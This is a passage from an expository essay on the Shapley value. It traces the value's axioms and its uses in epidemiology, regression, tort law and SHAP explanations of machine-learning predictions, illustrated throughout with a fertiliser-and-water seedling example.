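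Shapley gave a general rule for such problems in *A Value for n-Person Games* (1953). It gives each player their *Shapley value*, which is the amount they add, averaged over all the orders in which the players could join. If Clara joins the firm first, she adds £2,000 to its earnings and David then adds £28,000. If David joins first, he adds £10,000 and Clara then adds £20,000. Averaging over the two orders gives Clara £11,000 and David £19,000.

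According to the economist Roth, in *Introduction to the Shapley Value*, Shapley proposed to put a number on the "value" of playing a game. Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, describes the result as an evaluation of a player's prospects in advance, which is different from asking who caused the earnings. On this reading, £11,000 is what entering the negotiation is worth to Clara before she knows how it will go, and the average over orders expresses her uncertainty. Textbooks now more often present the value as a standard of fairness, as Endriss (2025) does in *Fairness in Coalitional Games*. Neither reading fits a seedling, because it has no prospects to evaluate once it has grown and no claim to fair treatment.

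### The formula

A cooperative game consists of a set $N$ of $n$ players and a *value function* $v$, which gives the amount $v(S)$ that each group $S$ of players can obtain by itself. The empty group obtains nothing, so $v(\emptyset) = 0$. The Shapley value of player $i$ is

$$\varphi_i(v) = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The difference in brackets is what player $i$ adds to the group $S$. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ arrive before $i$. The members of $S$ can arrive in $|S|!$ orders, the players who come after $i$ can arrive in $(n-|S|-1)!$ orders, and all $n$ players can arrive in $n!$ orders.

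In the seedling example, the players are fertiliser and water, and the value $v$ is the gain over the bare plot. This gain is 2 cm for fertiliser alone, 10 cm for water alone and 30 cm for both.

| Order | Fertiliser adds | Water adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fertiliser, then water | 2 cm | 28 cm | 30 cm |
| Water, then fertiliser | 20 cm | 10 cm | 30 cm |
| Average | 11 cm | 19 cm | 30 cm |

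Each treatment's share is the average of its effect when added to a bare plot and its effect when removed from a fully treated one. The effects of adding leave 18 cm of the total unassigned, and the effects of removing count that 18 cm twice, so the shares sum to the total.

### Why the axioms allow only one answer

Many other rules also produce shares that sum to 30. Shapley defended his with axioms, meaning conditions that a reasonable division should satisfy, and proved that only one rule satisfies them all. In their usual modern form there are four:

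- Efficiency: the shares sum to $v(N)$, the total that all the players obtain together.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every group that contains neither of them get the same share.
- Null player: a player who adds nothing to any group gets nothing.
- Linearity: if one game's values are the sum of two other games' values, each player's share is the sum of their shares in those two games, and multiplying every value by a constant multiplies every share by it.

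Shapley himself used three axioms. One of them, the "carrier" axiom, combined efficiency and the null-player condition, as Haeringer (1998) points out in *A New Weight Scheme for the Shapley Value*.

The proof breaks a game into simple pieces. For any group $T$, the *unanimity game* $u_T$ has the value 1 when all members of $T$ are present and 0 otherwise. Every game is a sum of multiples of such games, and *The Geometry of Cooperative Game Solutions* (2026) states the standard result that this can be done in only one way:

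$$v = \sum_{T} d(T)\,u_T$$

The number $d(T)$ is the *dividend* of the group $T$, a term from the economist John Harsanyi. It is the part of the value that appears only when all the members of $T$ are present. *Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value* (2023) gives a recursion for calculating dividends, which starts with the smallest groups and subtracts from each group's value the dividends of all the smaller groups inside it. For the seedlings, fertiliser has a dividend of 2 and water has 10, so the pair has a dividend of 30 − 2 − 10 = 18. The dividend of a pair is therefore the interaction, measured from the baseline.

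Now take one piece, $d(T)\,u_T$, and apply the axioms to it, as *Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value* (2025) does. Players outside $T$ never change its value, so the null-player axiom gives them nothing. The members of $T$ are interchangeable, so symmetry gives them equal shares. By efficiency those shares sum to $d(T)$, so each member gets $d(T)$ divided by the size of the group. Linearity then lets us add up the pieces:

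$$\varphi_i(v) = \sum_{T \ni i} \frac{d(T)}{|T|}$$

The axioms determined every step, so no other rule can satisfy them. The average over orders does satisfy them. In any single order, the players' successive additions sum to $v(N)$, so their averages do too. Swapping two interchangeable players in an order swaps the amounts they add, so their averages over all orders are equal. A null player adds zero in every order, so its average is zero. What a player adds in the sum of two games is the sum of what the player adds in each, so the averages also sum. The average over orders is therefore the same rule as the dividend formula.

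For the seedlings, the dividend formula gives fertiliser 2 + 18/2 = 11 cm and water 10 + 18/2 = 19 cm. This shows more than the average over orders because the 18 cm interaction stays separate until the last step, where each treatment gets half.

### What each axiom decides

Anyone who accepts all four axioms must attribute 11 cm to fertiliser. But the table of heights doesn't justify the axioms, so it matters what each one contributes.

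Efficiency presupposes a total that needs dividing, as in the case of Clara and David. A gardener deciding whether to stop buying fertiliser only needs to know that a watered seedling would lose 20 cm, and this number need not add up to a total with any other. The total also depends on the baseline. Suppose we divide the whole height of a person who is 170 cm tall. As with Northcott's corn plant, neither genes nor an environment produces any height alone, so the entire 170 cm is the dividend of the pair, and the Shapley value assigns 85 cm to each. This is a definite answer to the question Lewontin thought absurd, but the rule gives half of anyone's height to each cause, whatever their genes and upbringing were.

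That half follows from symmetry. Symmetry has some justification for the consultants, because either can refuse to join and either refusal destroys the same £18,000, so neither has the stronger threat. This bargaining argument doesn't apply to fertiliser and water. They are interchangeable in the part of the game worth 18 cm only because the value function leaves out everything else about them.

The value function can leave out the facts that determine how much each person contributed. Ann and Bob, the competitive bricklayers, lay 100 and 200 bricks a day alone and 600 together. The Shapley value credits Ann with 250 and Bob with 350, which happens to be what each of them laid when they worked together. Had they laid 300 each, the three totals would have been the same, and the Shapley value would still have credited Ann with 250. Because it uses only differences in totals, it can't recover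 the kind of contribution Sober had in mind, where one could find out who laid which brick.

Shapley knew that symmetry was optional. In his 1953 doctoral thesis, he wrote that players might differ in ways not included in the game, such as their ability to bargain, and he gave each player a weight. The *weighted Shapley value* divides each dividend in proportion to the weights of the players who share it. If water has twice the weight of fertiliser, the 18 cm splits into 12 and 6, and the shares become 22 cm for water and 8 cm for fertiliser. Changing the weights can give fertiliser any share between 2 and 20 cm, the shares it gets under the two orders.

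The weights are hard to interpret, even in economics. Haeringer describes an objection by the game theorist Guillermo Owen, who showed in 1968 that a larger weight can reduce a player's share. For example, suppose three players earn nothing alone. Players 1 and 2 earn 12 together, either of them earns 6 with player 3, and all three earn 12. The dividends of the pairs are 12, 6 and 6, so the dividend of the trio is 12 − 24 = −12. With equal weights, the shares are 5, 5 and 2. If player 3's weight triples, player 3 receives 9 instead of 6 from the two pairs, but also bears 7.2 instead of 4 of the trio's loss, and ends up with 1.8. Owen concluded that the weights measure how slowly a player joins the full group. This makes sense in terms of orders, because a player with a larger weight is more likely to arrive late and so to receive the gains or losses that arise only when everyone else is present.

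Haeringer's remedy is to invert the weights when a dividend is negative, so that a strong bargainer takes more of the gains and less of the losses. In the same game with weights of 1, 2 and 3, this gives player 1 a share of about −1.05, even though player 1 never lowers any group's earnings. If specialists can't easily find weights that represent bargaining power, it is unclear what could determine the relative weights of nitrogen and water.

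The null-player axiom is the easiest to defend if the shares are supposed to describe causes. A coloured label on the pot does nothing for a seedling, so it should get no credit. The axiom is harder to defend when people share an income, since a community may want to support members who can't work. *Null player neutrality in TU-games* (2026) studies a weaker condition that allows mixtures of the Shapley value and equal division. With the label as a third player, equal division gives each player 10 cm, and a half-and-half mixture gives 10.5 cm to fertiliser, 14.5 cm to water and 5 cm to the label, so neither correctly describes what caused the growth.

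The proof relies on linearity to treat the 2, the 10 and the 18 as separate amounts. Linearity also ties the result to a scale of measurement. On a logarithmic scale, fertiliser's share of the seedling's gain falls from 37% to 32%, and linearity gives no basis for choosing between centimetres and logarithms. *Advances in Value Theory* (1990) discusses a characterisation by Peyton Young that replaces linearity with the requirement that a player's share depend only on what that player adds to each group. This requirement is more natural for a measure of causal importance, and together with efficiency and symmetry it leads to the same rule. The 18 is still split equally because Young's version keeps symmetry.

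### Main effects and the Banzhaf value

The shares of 11 and 19 cm equal the main effects given earlier for fertiliser and water in a field where all four treatments are equally common. The two methods always match exactly when there are two factors, because a balanced experiment and an average over two orders both give equal weight to fertiliser's effect on dry plots and on watered ones. *Fast approximation of Shapley values* generalises the connection by treating each player as a factor with two levels, absent and present, and each group's value as the expected result of one experimental treatment.

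With three or more factors the two averages part. Suppose the gardener can also put a lamp over the plants. The lamp adds 3 cm by itself and does not interact with fertiliser alone or water alone, but all three treatments together yield a further 12 cm that no pair would produce. The fully treated seedling then reaches 10 + 2 + 10 + 3 + 18 + 12 = 55 cm, a gain of 45 cm. Fertiliser's effect depends on what else the seedling gets:

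| Other treatments | Fertiliser adds | Weight in the Shapley value | Weight in a balanced experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 cm | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Water | 20 cm | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| Lamp | 2 cm | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| Water and lamp | 32 cm | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Weighted average | | 15 cm | 14 cm |

The balanced experiment averages a factor's effect over every combination of the other factors, counting each combination equally. Game theorists call this average the *Banzhaf value*, after the lawyer John Banzhaf, who used it in 1965 to measure voting power. The Shapley value instead gives equal weight to each *number* of other factors and divides that weight equally among the combinations of that size, so it gives more weight to combinations with very few or nearly all of the other factors. With ten factors, the case in which none of the other nine is present has a weight of 1/10 in the Shapley value and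 1/512 in the Banzhaf value.

The Shapley values are 15 cm for fertiliser, 23 for water and 7 for the lamp, which sum to 45. The Banzhaf values are 14, 22 and 6, which sum to 42. The 3 cm difference comes from the dividend of 12 cm that arises only when all three treatments are combined. The Shapley value assigns a third of it to each treatment, while the Banzhaf value assigns a quarter to each and leaves a quarter unassigned. If this dividend were negative, the Banzhaf values would sum to more than the total.

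Failing to reach the total is a defect only if one wanted shares. The Banzhaf value has a different virtue, which *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games* (2010) describes: the values are the coefficients of the additive function that best fits the game by least squares. For the original four seedlings that function is

$$\text{height} = 5.5 + 11f + 19w$$

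where $f$ and $w$ are 1 if the seedling gets fertiliser or water and 0 if it doesn't. It misses every height by 4.5 cm, the interaction term from the analysis of variance. The gap between the bare plot and the fully treated one comes out at 30 only because the function puts both too low by the same amount. Someone who reads 11 and 19 as the separate effects of two treatments is reading the coefficients of a model that fits none of the data.

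Lewontin had complained that main effects change with the mix of treatments in the field. When the gardener waters nine plots in ten, fertiliser's main effect is 18.2 cm. The Shapley value stays at 11 cm in every field, as long as the baseline is the bare plot, because its weights come from counting orders rather than plots. But it equals fertiliser's average effect only in a balanced field, where half the plots are watered.

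### Attributable fractions

Epidemiologists measure how much of a disease a risk factor is responsible for by its *attributable fraction*, the proportion of cases in a population that would not have occurred without it. Kenneth Rothman explained in *Causes* (1976) why these fractions can sum to more than 100%. Many cases occur only when several component causes act together, and removing any one of them would have prevented the case, so the same case counts towards several fractions.

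Consistent with the lung cancer risks for smoking and asbestos, a population of 40,000 with 10,000 people in each exposure group would have 11 cases among people with neither exposure, 95 among those who only smoked, 67 among those who only worked with asbestos and 450 among those who did both, or 623 in all. Assuming the risks are causal, there would be 156 cases if nobody smoked, so smoking has an attributable fraction of 75%. If nobody had worked with asbestos there would be 212, so asbestos has a fraction of 66%. The fractions add up to 141%, although removing both exposures would still leave 44 cases.

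Geir Egil Eide and Olaf Gefeller proposed a way round this in 1995, by considering prevention in steps. If a campaign first eliminates smoking, it prevents 467 cases, and eliminating asbestos afterwards prevents another 112. In the reverse order, eliminating asbestos prevents 411 and eliminating smoking then prevents 168. As shares of all cases, these are *sequential* attributable fractions, and a factor's mean over all orders is its *average* attributable fraction. For smoking the mean is (467 + 168)/2 = 317.5 cases, or 51%, and for asbestos it is 261.5 cases, or 42%. Together they make up the 93% of cases that are preventable. Real studies rarely have four clean groups. Columbia Public Health's *Adjusted Attributable Fractions* describes the usual method, in which researchers fit a statistical model of the disease, reclassify everyone as unexposed to one factor, and sum the model's new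 predicted probabilities.

Gefeller and Mathias Land recognised in 1997 that the average attributable fraction was a Shapley value, and they used the axioms to justify it. The average already had a limited causal meaning. Given the risks, it is the expected reduction in cases from eliminating a factor when campaigns against the factors are carried out in random order. Eide and Gefeller's title presented the fractions as *aids in the selection of preventive strategies*, but no health authority chooses its policies at random.

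The average can be a poor guide to choosing a strategy. Suppose that 60 of 100 cases of a disease require exposure to both a solvent and a dust, while the other 40 come from a mould. The average fractions are 30% for the solvent, 30% for the dust and 40% for the mould. An authority with money for one campaign might therefore choose the mould and prevent 40 cases, when eliminating the solvent alone would have prevented 60. The attributable fractions of 60%, 60% and 40% are the right numbers for this decision, even though they sum to more than 100%. With money for two campaigns, the authority could prevent all 100 cases by tackling the mould and either the solvent or the dust. It would make that choice if it ranked the exposures by average fraction, but ranking them by attributable fraction would lead it to tackle the solvent and the dust, preventing only 60 cases.

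Epidemiologists have also divided interactions in other proportions. Among people with both exposures in the lung cancer data, smoking alone accounts for 84 of the 439 excess cases, asbestos alone for 56 and the interaction for 299. Splitting the interaction equally assigns 53% of the excess to smoking, while splitting it in proportion to the separate effects, 84 to 56, assigns 60%. The risks are compatible with either exposure having contributed more to the joint cases, or with there being no sense in which one contributed more. They therefore do not support the argument that proportional weights are more realistic because the stronger cause probably contributed more.

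Sometimes there is a reason to prefer one order. If a poor diet causes high blood pressure, which causes strokes, an average over all orders ignores the fact that diet comes before blood pressure. Mason and Tu (2008), in *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects*, complained that existing methods gave paradoxical or ambiguous results with several risk factors, and proposed a partition that follows the causal sequence. Researchers must know that sequence to use the method.

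Researchers nonetheless kept using average fractions to describe how the disease burden is distributed. In *Estimating average attributable fractions with confidence intervals for cohort and case-control studies*, Ferguson, Alvarez-Iglesias and colleagues (2016) showed how to calculate margins of error for the uncertainty that comes from studying a sample of patients. In the example above, choosing a different rule for dividing the interaction changed smoking's share of the excess by seven percentage points, a difference that more data would not reduce.

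### Relative importance in regression

In regression, the shares depend on the order even when the causes don't interact. A linear regression predicts an outcome from a weighted sum of variables, and statisticians measure its success by $R^2$, the proportion of the outcome's variance that the prediction accounts for. They often want to divide $R^2$ among the variables.

Suppose a gardener has not randomised the treatments, and plots with more fertiliser also tend to get more water. Both are measured in standard deviations, their correlation is 0.5, and height equals the amount of fertiliser plus twice the amount of water, so the causes are additive. Fertiliser alone accounts for 57% of the variance in height, partly because it also indicates how much water a plot gets. Water alone accounts for 89%. Together they account for 100%, so whichever enters the regression first is credited with the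 variance that both could predict. Fertiliser is credited with 57% if it enters first and 11% if it enters second.

In a 1980 textbook, Richard Lindeman, Peter Merenda and Ruth Gold suggested averaging over the orders, which here gives fertiliser 34% and water 66%. They did not mention Shapley, and other statisticians later reinvented the method several times. The pair's dividend is 100 − 57 − 89 = −46%, which represents overlap in what the variables predict. This negative dividend is split equally between the two variables.

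William Kruskal, a statistician at Chicago, considered more carefully what the average could mean. *Concepts of relative importance* (Kruskal, 1984) reviews several ways to interpret the relative importance of "independent variables, causes or determiners". Three years later, Kruskal called the concept ambiguous and found drawbacks in every way of making it precise. He thought it relatively acceptable to enter the variables one by one, but only where they have a known and relevant order. To extend this approach to cases without such an order, he proposed averaging over all orders, as a second-best convention for when the information that would have made the answer meaningful is missing.

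Another justification for averaging is uncertainty about which model is right. *A Theory of Dichotomous Valuation* (2018) treats each set of variables as a model that might be right and averages a variable's performance over all of them. If the researcher has no information about which variables belong in the model, one way of expressing this ignorance leads to the Shapley value and another to the Banzhaf value. This reasoning makes sense for choosing variables for a forecast, but it doesn't apply to the 40 cm seedling, since we know that it had both fertiliser and water.

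The average can also give credit to a variable that has no effect. Suppose height depends on water alone, but fertiliser tends to go to the same plots, with the same correlation of 0.5. Fertiliser by itself still accounts for 25% of the variance. Water alone accounts for 100%, so adding fertiliser contributes nothing more. Averaging therefore gives fertiliser (25 + 0)/2 = 12.5%. The null-player axiom does not prevent this, because it applies to the value function, which here measures prediction, and fertiliser does improve the prediction of height when the amount of water is unknown. The axioms apply only once a value function has been chosen, and do not determine whether it should measure predictions or effects. That choice became contentious again when researchers began using Shapley values to explain the outputs of machine-learning models.

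Groemping (2015) reviews measures of variable importance and observes that even the simplest ones raise the main controversies. One of these controversies concerns this case. People who want to know which variables would be useful for prediction can accept a positive share for fertiliser, but those who want to know what to do about the plants should reject it. "Shapley effects" later used the same averaging to divide the variance of a general function's output instead of $R^2$.

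### Sharing damages between wrongdoers

Courts are closer to Clara and David's position, since someone must bear the cost of an injury. Most American states once refused any compensation to a claimant whose own carelessness had contributed to an accident. By the mid-1980s, forty-four of them had adopted some form of comparative negligence, in which the court reduces the damages according to the claimant's share of the fault. This was difficult to apply to defective products, because a manufacturer can be liable for them without being at fault. In a 1978 California case, one judge likened the jury's task to comparing a quart of milk with a three-foot metal bar.

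Some lawyers therefore suggested comparing how much each party had *caused*. In *Causal Comparisons*, Strassfeld (1992) counted at least sixteen states that had adopted this approach or one that combined fault with causation. Critics commonly objected that it is nonsense to call one necessary cause more important than another, since necessity does not come in degrees; an embryo needs the sperm as much as the ovum. Strassfeld thought this objection went too far, because people say that Lenin mattered more than Stalin to the success of the Bolshevik revolution and seem to mean something by it.

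Kinds of causes are easier to compare than the causes of a single event. Careless driving may be a more important cause of road accidents than mechanical failure, in the sense that it causes more of them. But if one accident involved both a careless driver and a faulty brake, that statistic does not show which mattered more. Strassfeld quotes the philosopher Raymond Martin, who noted that if it did, one could weigh the causes of an accident without knowing any of its details.

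The economists Mario Rizzo and Frank Arnold had nevertheless built a formula on such general risks in 1980. Suppose that one defendant's act carries a 20% risk of injury by itself, another's carries a 40% risk, and both together carry an 80% risk. If the acts worked independently, the joint risk would be 1 − (0.8 × 0.6) = 52%. Rizzo and Arnold treated the remaining 28 points as synergy. They divided the 52 points in the ratio of the separate risks, one to two, and the synergy equally:

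$$\tfrac{1}{3}(52) + 14 = 31.3 \qquad\qquad \tfrac{2}{3}(52) + 14 = 48.7$$

The less dangerous act would thus bear 39% of the damages. A Shapley value based on the same three risks gives 20 + 10 = 30 points out of 80, or 37.5%. The results are close because both methods divide the synergy equally. They differ in how they treat the 8 points of overlap, the chance that each act alone would have been enough. The Shapley value deducts an equal amount from each defendant's share for this overlap.

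Rizzo and Arnold defended the equal split by arguing that if the harm needed both acts, neither deserves more weight. Strassfeld argued the reverse. He saw no basis for anything but equal shares where each act would have been enough alone, but thought unequal shares might be justified where the acts worked together. He also objected to counting the chance that only one of the acts would cause harm, because the court already knows that both did. In a 1986 paper, Kruskal objected that the formula treats harm as something that either occurs or doesn't, while real injuries range from a scratch to death, and that it requires probabilities nobody is likely to know.

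Strassfeld's objection about the synergy also applies to the Shapley value, which divides a dividend equally unless one gives up symmetry. He proposed judging how different the world would have had to be for each cause to be absent, and combining that judgement with the Uniform Comparative Fault Act, a model law under which juries must consider both the nature of each party's conduct and its causal relation to the damage. He expected any such apportionment to be rough and doubted that a more sophisticated method was achievable.

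Samuel Ferey and Pierre Dehez took the opposite view in *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* (2016), which explicitly brought Shapley's rule into tort law. Efficiency makes sense here if the aim is to compensate the victim in full. Suppose one act alone would have caused £2,000 of damage, another £10,000, and the two together caused £30,000. The defendants must then pay £30,000 between them, which the Shapley value splits into £11,000 for the first and £19,000 for the second. Symmetry is more doubtful in a courtroom. If the first defendant was drunk and the second merely inattentive, a judge might want the first to bear two thirds of the £18,000 that neither would have caused alone, which raises that defendant's bill to £14,000. A weighted Shapley value can do this, and the weights have a recognisable meaning here because they represent blame. But blame is a moral judgement,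 so weighting by it can make the division fairer without making it a measurement of what each defendant caused.

In *Cause and Context*, the philosopher Alex Kaiserman (2016) distinguishes whether an event is a cause from how much it contributed, two questions that writers on "degrees of causation" had treated as one. He holds that causing is all or nothing, but that events which jointly cause an effect can contribute to different extents, and he defends a probabilistic measure of that extent. *Partial Liability* (Kaiserman 2017) argues that a defendant should pay for a loss only to the degree that the wrongdoing contributed to it, because tort law exists to correct an injustice by one person to another, not to redistribute the costs of harm.

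On that view, a defendant owes £11,000 because the wrongdoing contributed £11,000 of the harm, so there has to be a fact about how much it contributed. An average over orders can't supply that fact, because £9,000 of the £11,000 comes from an agreement to split the interaction equally. The wrongdoers' contributions also may not add up to the whole loss, since weather, bad luck or the victim's own frailty may have contributed too. Full compensation would then require the defendants to pay for more than they had contributed, so Kaiserman's principle would leave the victim to bear part of the loss.

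## Shapley values for model predictions, 2010 to 2020

A bank's credit model may use dozens of facts about an applicant to estimate the probability of default, and an applicant whom the bank turns down will want to know which facts counted against them. These facts are the model's inputs, called *features*. If the features interact, there is no obvious way to divide the prediction among them, just as there is no obvious way to divide a seedling's height between fertiliser and water when those interact.

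Some models' predictions are easy to divide among the features. *Naive Bayes*, a simple method for sorting cases into classes, multiplies one factor for each feature, so the logarithm of its prediction is a sum with one term per feature. In *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010) explained a naive Bayes prediction about a passenger on the Titanic. The model gave her a 67% chance of survival, compared with 32% for passengers in general. Being female accounted for the increase, while travelling third class lowered her chance and being an adult lowered it slightly.

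Štrumbelj and Kononenko wanted a method that would work for any model, so that users would not have to learn a new kind of explanation whenever someone replaced the model with a better one.

### Feature values as players

Earlier general methods hid one feature at a time and measured how much the prediction changed. Štrumbelj and Kononenko showed how this can fail using the logical expression "1 OR 1", which is true if at least one of its two inputs is 1. Hiding either input doesn't change the result, because the other input still makes the expression true. The method therefore assigns zero importance to both inputs.

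To fix this, they hid every possible combination of features. They defined the value of a set of features as the model's average output when only those features are known, minus its average output when none are. These averages weight all combinations of the unknown features' values equally. In the OR example, the expected result is 3/4 when both inputs are unknown, since three of the four combinations give 1. Learning that either input is 1 raises it to 1. Each input alone is therefore worth 1/4, and the two together are also worth 1/4, so the interaction is 1/4 − 1/4 − 1/4 = −1/4. Splitting the interaction equally between the inputs leaves each with 1/4 − 1/8 = 1/8.

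They proved that dividing every interaction equally in this way gives the Shapley value. The players are the feature values of one input, such as being female, and the total to divide is the difference between the model's prediction for that input and its average prediction.

They justified the equal split by saying that an interaction would not exist without all the feature values involved, so all are equally responsible for it. Rizzo and Arnold had used the same argument to defend an equal split between two wrongdoers. The argument shows that the interaction can't be assigned to one feature alone. But two features can both be necessary without each contributing half, and the argument gives no reason to think that the interaction can be divided at all.

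The method also takes a lot of computation, because twenty features have more than a million subsets. Štrumbelj and Kononenko therefore estimated the shares from a random sample of feature orderings.

### SHAP and the additive explanation

The approach became popular under the name SHAP, short for "Shapley additive explanations". Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced the name after noticing that six existing methods gave explanations of the same form:

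$$g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i z_i$$

Here $z_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is present and 0 if it is absent, $\phi_0$ is the output with no features present, and $\phi_i$ is the share of feature $i$. LIME, one of the six, alters an input in many ways and fits a simple linear model to the resulting outputs. Two others, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, pass credit through a neural network from its output to its inputs.

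Lundberg and Lee wanted the shares of a prediction assigned to each feature to have three properties. *Local accuracy* means that the shares add up to the prediction. *Missingness* means that an absent feature gets a share of zero. *Consistency* means that if a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before to every set of other features, that feature's share must not fall. They concluded that only Shapley values have all three properties.

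Lundberg and Lee's proof relied on Young's characterisation of the Shapley value, which also requires symmetry, but they considered symmetry redundant here. However, a rule can satisfy their three properties as stated without being symmetric. For example, a rule that always introduces fertiliser before water gives fertiliser 2 cm of the seedling's gain and water 28 cm. Its shares add up to the total gain, it gives absent features nothing, and neither share can fall when that treatment's effects grow. The omission matters because symmetry requires the 18 cm interaction to be divided equally. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) includes a form of symmetry among its conditions for uniqueness.

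The word "additive" in SHAP describes the explanation, not the model. Suppose a program takes two inputs, fertiliser and water, and returns the heights in the seedling table. With the bare plot as the baseline, its additive explanation is $10 + 11f + 19w$:

| | Program's output | Additive explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10 cm | 10 cm |
| Fertiliser only | 12 cm | 21 cm |
| Water only | 20 cm | 29 cm |
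| Both | 40 cm | 40 cm |

The explanation is exact for the bare plot and the fully treated one, but 9 cm too high for the other two. Lundberg and Lee showed that, in general, Shapley values come from fitting a linear function to the model's outputs, with weights that force the fit to be exact when all the features are present and when none are. With two features, this fit spreads the interaction equally over the two cases in between. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) describes attributions as "a kind of forced linearization of the function".

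Shapley values don't depend on how the model behaves near the input and are unrelated to its slope there, as Bordt and von Luxburg (2023) point out in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*. For example, a small change in fertiliser near the full dose changes the seedling's height at a rate of 20 cm per dose, but fertiliser's Shapley value is 11 cm. Philosophers and programmers have sometimes mistakenly thought that SHAP finds the straight line that best fits the model close to the input. Watson (2022), in *Conceptual challenges for interpretable machine learning*, compares SHAP to drawing a tangent to a curve.

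### What it means for a feature to be absent

A seedling can grow without fertiliser, but most models cannot run without one of their inputs. Someone has to decide what the output counts as when a feature is missing, which means choosing a value function. Write $x$ for the input to explain, $S$ for the set of features present and $\bar S$ for the rest. There are three common choices:

$$\text{Baseline:}\quad v(S) = f(x_S,\, b_{\bar S})$$

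$$\text{Interventional:}\quad v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,\, X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

$$\text{Conditional:}\quad v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr]$$

The baseline version replaces the values of missing features with those from one chosen alternative input $b$, such as the bare plot. The interventional (or marginal) version draws them at random from a background distribution, regardless of the values of the features present. The conditional version averages only over background cases that share those values. All three versions subtract $v(\emptyset)$ so that the empty set has value zero.

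The baseline version is an interventional one whose background consists of a single input. The interventional and conditional versions agree when the features are independent, and generally disagree otherwise. Suppose a gardener gives half the plots both treatments and the other half neither, so the average height is 25 cm and the fully treated seedling is 15 cm taller. Any plot that got one treatment also got the other, so learning that a plot got either one raises its expected height to 40 cm, and the conditional version credits each treatment with 7.5 cm. The interventional version credits fertiliser with 5.5 cm and water with 9.5 cm, because it also runs the program on plots with only one treatment, although the field has none.

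The conditional version can even credit a feature that the model ignores. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, imagined a removal company whose model gives every man a score of 1 and every woman 0, regardless of how well they lift. Among the applicants, 50% are men who lift well, 40% are men who don't, and 10% are women who don't. The average score is 0.9, so a man who lifts well scores 0.1 above it. The conditional version attributes 0.05 to being male and 0.05 to lifting well, because every good lifter in this population is a man. The interventional version attributes the full 0.1 to being male. Someone using the conditional version to check the model for discrimination would wrongly conclude that ability counted as much as sex.

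Merrick and Taly then changed the model so that it scores 1 only for men who lift well. This model treats the two features alike, but they found that existing methods divided the same applicant's score very differently:

| How the method replaces missing features | Being male | Lifting well |
|---|---|---|
| From applicants who share the known features (conditional) | 0.028 | 0.472 |
| From all applicants (interventional) | 0.050 | 0.450 |
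| From all applicants, each feature separately | 0.075 | 0.475 |
| With all combinations equally likely | 0.375 | 0.375 |

All four rows are exact Shapley values. The first three give little credit to being male because 90% of the applicants are men.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP by the conditional version, but to simplify computation they suggested assuming that the features are independent, which turns it into the interventional version. Other researchers then tried to improve on this approximation. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argued instead that the interventional version was the correct definition. A program's inputs cause its output, and an analyst can change one input while leaving the others alone, even if the corresponding facts always go together in the world. The interventional version describes the average result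 of doing so. It requires no theory of how income affects savings or how one treatment affects another, only that the program computes its output from its inputs.

This is convincing if the question is how the program works. The conditional version instead gives the output one could expect from the program after learning only some of the features. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposed another value function, for people who want to know how the prediction would change if a feature changed in the world and altered other features in turn. Using this function requires knowing how the features affect each other.

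The conditional version also has a practical weakness, which Sundararajan and Najmi demonstrated with data on 442 diabetes patients. They trained a linear model that used only three of ten features, but conditional attributions calculated directly from the data also gave credit to the other seven. When they added a tiny amount of noise to the measurements, every measurement became unique, so any one of them was enough to identify the patient. Whichever feature came first in an order then got the whole difference, and all ten features received identical shares.

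Sundararajan and Najmi concluded that having so many versions made the uniqueness result "meaningless". Shapley's theorem still holds, but they were right that it can't show that a prediction has only one correct attribution. They preferred the baseline version, which never credits a feature the model doesn't use, but choosing the baseline is difficult. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) points out that the common all-zero baseline can be arbitrary. For example, if the features include height and weight, nobody has a value of zero for either.

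### One prediction and two fields

The interventional version is now the usual one, so it is worth working through for the seedlings. The program predicts 40 cm for a seedling with both treatments. In a background where half the plots get water and, independently, half get fertiliser, the average prediction is 20.5 cm. It rises to 26 if only fertiliser is known to be present and to 30 if only water is. Averaging over the two orders gives

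$$\text{Fertiliser: } \tfrac12\bigl[(26-20.5)+(40-30)\bigr] = 7.75 \qquad \text{Water: } \tfrac12\bigl[(30-20.5)+(40-26)\bigr] = 11.75$$

If the gardener waters 90% of the plots instead, the average is 28.1 cm, and it becomes 37.2 with fertiliser known and 30 with water known:

$$\text{Fertiliser: } \tfrac12\bigl[(37.2-28.1)+(40-30)\bigr] = 9.55 \qquad \text{Water: } \tfrac12\bigl[(30-28.1)+(40-37.2)\bigr] = 2.35$$

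The program, the plant and the prediction are the same in both fields, but water is the more important feature in the first and fertiliser in the second, by a factor of four.

A result that Merrick and Taly proved explains the reversal. An interventional attribution is the average of the baseline attributions against each member of the background. There are only four kinds of plot to compare the seedling with:

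| Compared with a plot that got | Fertiliser's share | Water's share | Plots in first field | Plots in second field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 11 cm | 19 cm | 25% | 5% |
| Fertiliser only | 0 cm | 28 cm | 25% | 5% |
| Water only | 20 cm | 0 cm | 25% | 45% |
| Both | 0 cm | 0 cm | 25% | 45% |

The shares in each row are fixed, and only the weights change. In the second field, most of the other plots have water, so water rarely distinguishes this seedling's plot from them.

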